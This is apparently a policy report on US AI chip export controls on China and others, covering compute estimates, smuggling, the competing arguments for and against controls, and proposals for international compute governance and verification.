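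Military risk best predicts outright refusal, since the presumption of denial in both 2023 and 2025 followed the list of arms embargoes. This is partly circular, because Washington embargoes countries it already regards as hostile or dangerous. Diversion risk explains the licence requirements for Singapore and Brazil, neither of which threatens the United States. But the Bureau has not published a measure of that risk, so outsiders cannot check whether these five countries had the highest levels.

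Commerce and diplomacy explain changes over time much better than any of these factors. China had the same ruling party and much the same military ambitions in April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, as in December, when Trump offered it the much stronger H200. Tencent was approved to buy about 200 times as much computing power as a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Officials can review both kinds of transaction, so the approval and the rental limit don't strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to derive both from one view of the military danger. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

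Personal and institutional rivalries within an administration can also affect which countries face restrictions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations on the November rule: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If the Treasury had lost the argument over that rule, Malaysia and Brazil might have no licence requirement today.

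These explanations cannot be separated precisely using a handful of countries and four years of policy, especially since most American allies are also democracies. But countries hostile to the United States seem more likely to be refused chips, those suspected of diverting chips are more likely to face extra paperwork, and commercial interests help to explain the exceptions. Being a democracy does little to help a country get chips if Washington suspects its traders of reselling them.

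### What buyers can expect

Governments that depend on American chips have complained more about their own place in the ranking than about the principle of controls. The diffusion framework put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and seventeen outside it. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the whole Union was an economic opportunity for the United States and no threat to its security. The division was also awkward in practice because companies expect to move goods freely within the single market, including between Germany, which was in the top tier, and Poland, which was not.

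Southeast Asian governments have to keep both great powers satisfied. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, and Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. The November rule applied to both countries anyway. Its exception for American companies may be particularly unwelcome there, because Microsoft can fill a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a local competitor would need, leaving an American company in control of the computing power Malaysia gets.

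Countries refused American chips cannot easily switch to Chinese ones. Huawei makes too few, and in May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using its Ascend AI processors could break American export rules. Chinese open-weight models are easier to obtain and cannot be recalled. After Washington required licences for two American models in June, a government could reasonably see that as an advantage. But Beijing has discussed restricting exports of its advanced models, and Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Chinese industry fears Washington may restrict Chinese open-weight models.

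India shows how quickly the terms of access can change. It had free access to American chips before January 2025, was nominally subject to an allowance under the framework for four months, and then had free access again. Its government did nothing to cause either change. For a country planning a data centre that takes years to build, this uncertainty could be as damaging as a strict but stable limit.

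### China's charge of protecting dominance

Chinese officials say that the United States uses security as an excuse to hold back a competitor. After the November rule, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of having "generalized the concept of national security" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the enforcement of American law on dealings between other countries (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The Commerce Ministry had complained similarly in October, when the American government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or the Party.

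American officials have conceded much of this charge. In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for unchallenged American technological dominance. In explaining the November rule, the Commerce Department described the United States as the global leader in advanced computing and promised to promote American technology abroad, CBS News reported.

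But a government can want dominance for security reasons, and the military concern is not obviously a pretext. The same chips can help sell advertisements or plan an air campaign, and the Chinese military buys commercial AI. A policy meant only to enrich American companies would let Nvidia sell more chips to China, as Huang has repeatedly asked. The charge fits the offer of the H200 better than the original ban, because the offer's stated purpose was to support American technology.

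The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is descriptively accurate, since the rule applies to a Malaysian company that rents Taiwanese-made chips to a Chinese customer in Malaysia. But China has claimed a similar power. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, and it suspended the measure only after Trump and Xi reached a truce.

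## How are these judgements used to argue for and against restricting chips?

Many supporters of the chip controls start from distrust of the Chinese Communist Party. To justify a ban on selling chips, they need several further claims, most of them about chips rather than the party.

### From distrust to denial

Amodei made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought American companies would have that many chips, but that China could not make enough good ones and would have them only if it could buy or smuggle them.

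If China got the chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which both countries had powerful AI. He did not think they would stay level, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and had a large industrial base. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while, and they might use it to build better AI and make their lead durable. He also argued that the Chinese government had violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad, and would be freer to do both if its AI matched America's. He concluded that America should keep the chips from China.

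That essay gives evidence about the conduct of only one government. To prefer the "unipolar" world, a reader also has to believe that the United States would use such an advantage well, which Amodei largely assumed in the essay.

He added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But it is hard to block military uses without blocking civilian ones too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, concludes in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that American exporters cannot confirm who uses a chip inside China or for what. It also cites dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Someone who fears the Chinese army will take this as a reason to sell China no chips at all, but that policy would also keep them from Chinese hospitals.

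In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, Tarun Chhabra (2025) explained why supporters of restrictions concentrate on chips. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security and worked on technology policy in President Biden's White House. He said that China has most of what AI development needs. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it produces far more graduates in science and engineering. Its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's. Chhabra thought that China lagged meaningfully only in compute, and that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most important factor America could control.

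He asked for tighter limits on chip-making equipment, since a country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but would struggle to reproduce the machines that make them. He also wanted to keep Chinese-owned companies from renting American chips or using the best American models. He urged the administration not to sell China the H200, but Trump approved its sale six days later.

### Where the 4 per cent comes from

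This argument depends on the factual claim that restrictions change who leads. Anthropic's essay of May 2026 supports the claim with two numbers, one of which is the estimate that puts Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at 4 per cent of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis of the two companies' published plans by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the same figure. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the processing power of each chip.

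For Nvidia, he assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025 and 50 per cent more in 2026. For Huawei, his median guess was one million chips in 2026, in line with the higher public estimates, and his high guess was two million. The 4 per cent comes from the high guess. Under the median guess, Huawei makes less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. Anthropic therefore used the higher figure, although a lower one would have supported its argument better.

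McGuire also worked on these controls in government, so he has some stake in their success. But in September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gave a similar estimate of less than 4 per cent for that year, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

Other supporters' figures are less independent than they look. David Feith, a former Trump official, told Congress in June 2026 that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States. He took this figure from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours controls. Chhabra told the Senate that American-designed chips probably outnumbered China's by about a hundred to one. McGuire reports a Commerce Department estimate of 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia expected to make four to five million, a ratio of 20 to 25 to one. The ratio approaches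 a hundred to one only after adjusting for the higher quality of the American chips.

The 4 per cent figure also compares only two companies' output in a single year. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and every foreign chip that China has bought, smuggled or rented.

### Eleven to one

Anthropic also says that stricter rules would give America access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It attributes this figure to "one study", without saying who wrote the study or what method it used. Readers can at least judge whether the figure is plausible by comparing it with other estimates, such as those in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) and *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), an essay by Phillips-Robins and Tan, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment.

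| Source | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 to 1 in the high case for Huawei, over 33 to 1 in the median case |
| Institute for Progress | Computing power made in 2026 that each country obtains, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 1 up to 49 to 1 |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Each country's whole stock of AI chips in April 2026 | 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1 |
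| Epoch AI | Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | About 7 to 1 |
| Anthropic's "one study" | Access to compute if America tightens its rules | About 11 to 1 |

A ratio of eleven to one is therefore plausible, but it is within the range Phillips-Robins and Tan give for the present. If the unnamed study measured the same thing, stricter rules would keep America's advantage about where it is.

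Loosening the rules could have a much larger effect. The Institute for Progress estimated that unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would cut America's advantage over China in newly made computing power from at least 21-fold to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold. The size of the remaining advantage depends on how much China buys and whether American developers learn to use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that only Nvidia's newer chips support.

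Percentages in this debate depend on the baseline. IAPS calculates that about 890,000 H200s, the most it thinks the January 2026 rule would allow, would raise China's processing power by over 250 per cent above its projected 2026 baseline. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates of China's total, one from counting chips and one from counting the work they do, and both come to about 2.7 or 2.8 million H100-equivalents. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so adding 890,000 would raise that total by about a third. IAPS's baseline must have been far smaller, perhaps a single year's domestic production.

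Amodei asked whether China would get millions of chips. By ChinaTalk's estimates, it already has the equivalent of millions, and American companies have many times more. His argument presented a choice between two starkly different worlds, but it now depends on how many times more computing power American companies have than China.

### How many months the controls are worth

How far a country trails in AI depends on more than how many chips it has. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to McGuire. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute would be about 19 months behind if nothing else mattered. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers are actually six to seven months behind. They have made up the difference of roughly a year through some mixture of skill, copying and concentrating their chips on a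 few projects.

Suppose America's advantage would have been only two to one without the controls. The same method then gives a gap of nearly six months if nothing else mattered, and a third of that is about two months. The controls would therefore have added four or five months to the gap. This estimate is very rough, because it applies a national total to individual models and assumes the third stays constant. But it suggests that the controls have delayed China by months without deciding which country comes first, which is how Grunewald described the choice.

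It also shows how large an advantage in compute would be needed for the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for. With the third unchanged, a 12-month lead would require more than 70 times as much compute as China's developers have. If those developers lost every other means of keeping up, 10 times as much would be enough. Anthropic can hope to stop some distillation and theft, but American law can't prevent Chinese engineers from developing good ideas of their own.

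Some critics think the controls encourage those ideas. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (January 2025) warned that shortages were leading Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently and might be speeding up China's progress. Amodei's answer was that if a new method halves the cost of training a model, companies generally spend the saving on a better model. Once American companies learn the method, they gain as much from each chip as DeepSeek does, and they have more chips. He thought the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, so he saw DeepSeek's savings as normal progress.

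The answer is convincing as long as American and Chinese developers can use each other's ideas. DeepSeek published its methods, so Americans could use them quickly. Brookings may still be right that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient, but it would have to show that this gain was larger than the loss from having fewer chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers have repeatedly named compute as their biggest constraint.

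The controls may matter more for how many copies of a model a country can run than for how good the model is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees" whose number depends on the available chips. If America and China had equally good models, a tenfold advantage in compute would let America run about ten times as many copies. On this view, China could catch up in model quality while the controls still limited how much it could use its models.

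### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, disagreed with Amodei about most of chip policy but also played down smuggling, pointing out that the servers in question were eight feet tall and weighed two tons.

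Both men seem to have underestimated smuggling. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. At the price Amodei gave for DeepSeek's chips, around $20,000 each, 660,000 would be worth about $13 billion. Trade records are consistent with large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

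Smuggling on this scale weakens the claim that the controls work as intended, but it also lets supporters argue that better enforcement would make them more effective. If enforcement had stopped all smuggling, America's advantage might be 15 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. By the rough method above, this would add only about a month to the lead.

China could be getting more computing power by renting chips than by smuggling them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of them are available for rent. That is more than three times China's supply on ChinaTalk's figures. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much of this rentable computing power Chinese customers have used, so the effect of the November 2026 rule on remote access is hard to predict.

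Distillation needs far fewer chips than developing a frontier model, so limits on compute affect it least. It may become more attractive as the gap widens, because a developer that is further behind has more to copy. Chhabra's proposal to restrict access to American models addresses distillation more directly than a chip ban does.

China's chip industry is growing quickly from a low base. The Institute for Progress cites a forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei at the end of 2026 as at the beginning. But foreign controls on equipment limit the quality of those processors. McGuire noticed that Huawei's plans of September 2025 showed its next chip performing worse than its existing one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus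 2, the largest in the world.

The controls probably contributed to this growth, but government funding came first. Anthropic observes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip fund years before the controls. Chinese chipmakers also needed customers, though, and before 2022 most Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an opinion piece hostile to the controls, reports that Huawei now claims more than four million developers on its software platform, compared with almost none three years ago. The controls probably helped Huawei find those users. Beijing's refusal of most H200s has since had the same effect, and America cannot reverse that refusal by relaxing its own rules.

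### Four kinds of argument

People can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about chip controls. Their arguments differ in whether they support controls and whether they depend on distrust of the Chinese government.

| | Depends on distrust of the Chinese government | Does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| For controls | A government that abuses its power should not have the means to gain more | Fewer contestants make a race safer, and scarce chips are something to bargain with |
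| Against controls | Selling China older chips keeps it dependent and denies Huawei customers | The danger is small or unproven, or it matters little who is first |

#### For controls, because of who rules China

Amodei and Chhabra both make arguments of this kind. Chhabra calls the contest one between "systems of government, not peoples", and fears that AI would help the Party expand its censorship, surveillance and social engineering.

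The best reply is that even if all of this is true, having fewer chips might change little, since year-old models are good enough for much surveillance. Supporters of restrictions can answer with RAND's point that the number of chips matters. With a tenth as many chips, a censor's office can read fewer messages and an army can run fewer hacking agents.

Distrusting a government also doesn't settle which dealings with it a company or a country should refuse. In a leaked memo of July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although he admitted that this would probably enrich dictators. He still opposed building large training centres there. These positions are consistent, because taking a government's money is different from giving it computing power. But to reach them he had to judge what each transaction would let the government do, as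 well as how far to trust it.

#### For controls, whoever rules China

A person who thought the two governments equally bad might still want to keep chips from one of them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually increases the danger. If every country with enough money could train frontier models, many more countries would have to sign an agreement to slow down. This reasoning would equally support China withholding chips from America, but only America and its allies are in a position to withhold them.

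But chip controls would reduce the race from two countries to one only if China fell so far behind that American companies stopped worrying about it. Even then, those companies would still be racing one another.

Bargaining power is a second reason that does not depend on who rules. Anthropic thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed a rule that a negotiator could use, though he did not propose it for that purpose. As Phillips-Robins and Tan describe it, America would approve chip sales only while it had at least ten times as much data-centre compute as China.

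But America can bargain with chips only if it is willing to sell them. Chhabra wants to keep China behind in chips "for as long as possible", and thinks trading advanced technology for rare earths is a trap. A government that followed his advice could threaten to tighten the controls but could not credibly offer to lift them. Beijing has also made the offer less valuable by turning down most of the H200s that Washington approved.

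#### Against controls, while distrusting Beijing

Sacks also wanted America to beat China, but he thought selling it chips would help. He argued in 2025 that if America refused to sell, Huawei would have the whole Chinese market to itself and could use the revenue and experience to compete around the world. He preferred to sell chips somewhat behind the best, so that Chinese developers would keep building on American technology. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said at the time that he wanted them to become "addicted" to it.

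Chhabra replied that the Party would tolerate only other countries' addiction to Chinese products. He cited its policy of "dual circulation", which aims to make China independent of foreign supplies while other countries depend on Chinese ones. On this account, China would buy American chips only as long as it needed them.

The two sides also make opposite predictions about Huawei's exports. Sacks thought that selling American chips to China would weaken Huawei abroad by taking away its customers at home. Anthropic thinks it would strengthen Huawei abroad, because Huawei chips that China no longer needed could go into data centres elsewhere. Who is right depends on whether Huawei lacks buyers or chips. At present it seems to lack chips, since SMIC and the shortage of memory keep its output below Chinese demand. That could change after several years of investment, so Sacks's argument is stronger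 in the long run than in 2026.

The H200 tested both predictions, and neither did well. In December 2025, within days of Trump's decision to allow the sales, Sacks himself said that China appeared to be rejecting the chips because it wanted to make its own. Beijing may still be holding out for better chips. McGuire had called its earlier refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers. For now, China's refusal makes Sacks's policy less effective and the supporters' fears less urgent.

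The same problem may arise in other countries. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises the belief in Washington that America can "lock in" its advantage, including the assumption that governments will readily give up sovereignty for American technology. If an exporter can cut off its customers at any time, they have a reason to look for another supplier.

Phillips-Robins and Tan offer a compromise for an administration that has already decided to sell. America would sell chips no better than those China can make in quantity, and would limit their number to keep an advantage of about eight or nine to one. Huawei would face competition, and China would gain little from progress in American chip design. Maintaining such a specific ratio would require better production figures than those cited so far. Phillips-Robins and Tan say that the research firm SemiAnalysis put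 Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, while McGuire says that the same firm expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished ones because of the memory shortage.

#### Against controls, without the comparison

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued throughout 2025 that the controls had failed. In May he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years while Chinese companies improved. In July he dismissed the worry about military use, saying that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips that Washington could cut off at any time. He had also called the contest a "long-term, infinite race", which makes it less important who is ahead in a given year.

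Huang did not consistently reject the comparison between governments. In November he said China was going to win the AI race, then issued a statement that it was vital for America to win by attracting the world's developers. The statement is close to Sacks's argument. Huang's distinctive claim in 2025 was that selling the chips carried little military danger.

His point about the armed forces is reasonable for weapons that must work in a war. It does not apply to a model that a commercial laboratory trains on American chips and the military then uses, because the military would still have the model if the supply of chips were cut. The tenders that IAPS describes suggest that the military is more likely to get AI this way.

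Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA Group, rejects more of the supporters' case. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces the controls to the idea that China would misuse AI and, if it reached artificial general intelligence first, would gain "unspecified advantages". He is right to call them unspecified, because supporters seldom say how the leader would use its extra months. Triolo and Graylin had already argued in a joint article in January 2025 that an AI arms race could have no winners, so their views should not count as independent.

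Chhabra can point to at least one specific advantage, in hacking. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and at its peak made requests faster than any human could. The AI was Anthropic's own model, Claude, so the attackers needed only accounts with an American company, not a Chinese lead in AI or a stock of advanced chips. The episode shows that AI helps hackers, but it supports tighter control over who can use a model much more strongly than it supports denying China the chips to build one.

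Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, gives another reason to doubt the importance of finishing first in a single AI race. He told a House committee that China is running several AI races at once and cares more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about artificial general intelligence. If so, a few months' delay at the frontier would hurt China less than US policymakers assume. But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of compute and capital, so China might also race for artificial general intelligence if it had the chips.

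### When the speaker has something to sell

Most of those arguing over chip controls would gain if their side won. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They may also leave more chips for Anthropic to buy, because the H200 and Nvidia's newer chips compete for much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity, according to the Institute for Progress. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, and Triolo's clients include companies that want to do business in China.

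Testimony is less informative when the speaker has an interest in the matter, because they might say the same thing whatever the truth was. Suppose you think the controls are equally likely to have failed or succeeded. If Huang would call them a failure 95 per cent of the time when they had failed and 90 per cent of the time when they had succeeded, hearing him say so should raise your estimate of failure only from 50 to 51 per cent. If an analyst with nothing to gain would say it 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 40 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing it from them should raise your estimate from 50 to 67 per cent.

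None of this applies to an argument that listeners can check for themselves. The soundness of Amodei's reply about efficient training doesn't depend on who makes it. His company's claims about distillation are harder to check, because they depend largely on private records of who used its models and how. OpenAI and Google also condemn the practice, but they compete with the same Chinese developers.

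Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Sacks's admission that China was turning down the H200 undermined his own policy. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, which Chhabra presents as a sacrifice of near-term profit, is some evidence that the company means what it says about China, though the ban also benefits Anthropic by making distillation harder.

*When the chips are down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors, examines how technology firms use the threat from China in policy arguments. Firms were doing this well before the current chip controls. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which advised him to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted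 material and American ones could not. Anthropic and Nvidia both cite the threat, Anthropic to argue for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones. The threat may be real in every case, but each company tends to use it to support a policy that suits its business.

The most useful evidence therefore comes from people who sell neither chips nor models. Epoch AI, one such group, is not entirely independent, because OpenAI paid for one of its mathematics benchmarks. But its estimate of chip smuggling through Malaysia relies on official trade statistics, which anyone can check, including Nvidia and Anthropic.

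## Can compute be governed without trusting any one state?

Because it is hard to judge which government would use AI better, some researchers have designed arrangements for governments that distrust each other.

| Arrangement | What it restricts | Who checks | Who enforces | Trust that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency and chip agreement | Chip imports by states without approved AI rules | The agency's inspectors | Countries that export chips | Exporters must apply the rules to themselves and their friends |
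| Mutual threat of sabotage | Any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI | Each state's spies | Each state, by sabotage | Rivals must read the evidence correctly and not overreact |
| Slowdown backed by a threat to trade | The pace of development in both countries | Each state would have to check the other | The United States, by restricting trade | Washington must slow down too, and drop the threat if China complies |
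| Monitored halt | Frontier development, once governments decide to stop it | International monitors | The participating governments | Participants must be willing to act against a powerful cheat |

### Chips for states that accept inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar exchange for chips.

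Each government would first regulate training runs above a threshold, currently 10^26 operations, about five times the number used to train GPT-4. Developers would announce such runs in advance, later submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need permission. An International AI Agency would check that governments were enforcing these rules. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a state without the agency's certificate could not import the most advanced chips.

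Belfield thinks this could be easier to enforce than the nuclear rules because so few firms are involved. Each good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. An agency could also treat buyers more consistently than Washington does, because Poland, Brazil and Saudi Arabia would face the same published test.

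But the threat of losing imports works only on importers. If the United States broke the rules, the agency could withdraw its certificate, and Taiwan would then have to stop supplying the country it relies on for protection. The nuclear treaty has the same weakness, since it let five powers keep their weapons. Some governments already suspect that chip rules would be unequal too. Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In July, China had launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. An agency that China's partners regarded as American would have trouble gaining access to their data centres.

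Belfield also suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models in a joint project, which would seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. A reader who distrusts the US government could reject this project and still accept the agency.

### Threatening to sabotage each other

Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to use that danger to keep one another in check. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

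Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state started an AI project that might let it dominate the others, its rivals would learn of it through spying. They could disrupt the training run with a cyberattack or, if that failed, bomb the data centre. Knowing this, no state would start such a project. Rivals would have reason to act whether they feared that the project would succeed or that its makers would lose control of it, so the threat applies equally to democracies and dictatorships. To prevent a small incident from becoming a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see some of what happens inside them.

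Their plan for chips, which they call compute security, is meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. It involves recording shipments, keeping inventories and adding features that report a chip's location, much as governments track uranium. The plan does little to restrain China or the United States.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers already deter one another with the threat of sabotage. The public evidence cannot settle this. Nobody has shown that a government has sabotaged a rival's frontier training run, which could mean either that the threat is working or that nobody takes it seriously. One of their own historical examples is discouraging, because the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

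It would also be hard to say when ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance. American companies release stronger models every few months, and a government that waited for certainty might wait too long. Barnett and Scher add that the arrangement is stable only if states can see and damage one another's projects. AI laboratories would therefore need enough security to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but not enough to keep out foreign spies. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate.

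One proposal is for governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to monitor and stop frontier AI development, before they agree on whether to use it. A government that doubts frontier AI is dangerous could support this as a precaution, but it would still have to let monitors in.

### A slowdown that China might accept

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to "throttle" China to get a deal that binds both countries.

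A simple calculation, made for this report, shows why refusing could be sensible. Suppose China's leaders value equality with the United States at 1 and permanent second place at 0.5, and give themselves a 30 per cent chance of catching up if nobody slows down. Refusing the deal is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, while signing it and staying second is worth 0.5. A threat would change their minds if they expected it to reduce the value of refusing by more than 0.15. So would a deal that gave them a good enough chance of equality. If they believed that an unrestrained race carried a 25 per cent risk of disaster, which they valued at 0, and that the deal would remove that risk, refusing would be worth only about 0.49 and they would sign without a threat.

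Withholding chips may not be much of a threat by itself to a government that has turned down most of the H200s it could have had. Restricting wider trade would hurt China more, but China can hit back. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* recalls that Trump backed down in the 2025 trade war after "massive – and effective – Chinese retaliation". McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with China would cost the American economy over $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He also says the United States depends less on China than China depends on the world economy. Washington can use that difference only if other countries join in, because it cannot cut off China's trade with the rest of the world by itself.

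The United States might need a deal less than Salib assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if they could not follow American ones. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and might slow down too. This is one forecast, and Chinese developers might get better at working alone once they had to.

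### How inspectors could check a limit

Two states that agreed to limit training would each need a way to tell whether the other was complying. The methods Belfield describes would work together roughly as follows.

1. Each state declares its large data centres, and the other compares the list with satellite pictures and electricity use.
2. Every advanced chip has a unique number, and a register follows it from the factory through each sale until somebody scraps it.
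3. Auditors receive anonymised reports on how the declared data centres use their chips. They might also send a cryptographic challenge to chips picked at random. A chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared training, and the auditors learn nothing else about its work.
4. Inspectors visit to count the chips, look for tampering, and compare what they find with the register and the reports.

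This works much better if the limit is high. Belfield expects that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, which might be possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Nobody could hide a run that large, but one of 10^26 operations would be easier to hide. At the efficiency assumed earlier for an H100, about 16,000 chips could complete it in six months, drawing roughly 20 megawatts, no more than many commercial data centres.

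A register would also miss chips that disappeared before it began. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, which would be enough for about 40 such runs at once. Developers can split a run among several small sites, though this makes training harder. They use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so a report that a data centre is busy does not show whether it is training a model. Both countries might close their military sites to inspectors.

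A fixed ceiling would weaken even if nobody cheated. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei believes, after two years developers could use 10^26 operations to build a model that would take 16 times as many today. Belfield accepts that large gains in efficiency, or better methods for training across separate sites, would make his proposals much less attractive.

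### What a hidden data centre would be worth

Suppose that states A and B each own a million H100s and agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. B hides 50,000 of its chips, or 5 per cent, at secret sites of 10,000 each and uses them together for one six-month training run. That run can perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations. Computing power for the largest models has been growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, so B's breach of the limit is equivalent to about ten months of ordinary growth.

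Let each month gained be worth one point to B. If A discovers any of the sites, the run ends, B gains nothing, and B loses 20 points because A stops selling it chips and resumes the race. B's expected gain is

(chance of escaping × months gained) − (chance of being caught × 20).

If A has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site, its chance of finding at least one of five is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other hidden shares and for a 10 per cent chance per site. All these values are invented.

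| Share of chips hidden | Months gained if B escapes | Chance of being caught (5% per site) | B's expected gain | Chance of being caught (10% per site) | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 5% | −1.0 | 10% | −2.0 |
| 5% | 10 | 23% | +2.9 | 41% | −2.5 |
| 10% | 15 | 40% | +1.2 | 65% | −7.7 |
| 20% | 21 | 64% | −5.2 | 88% | −15.0 |

Hiding 1 per cent of its chips would be pointless for B, because 10,000 chips could not reach even the legal limit in six months, while hiding 20 per cent would be too risky. Between those amounts, B can gain more than the present American lead and will probably avoid detection. Doubling the chance of finding each site from 5 to 10 per cent is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, however many chips B hides.

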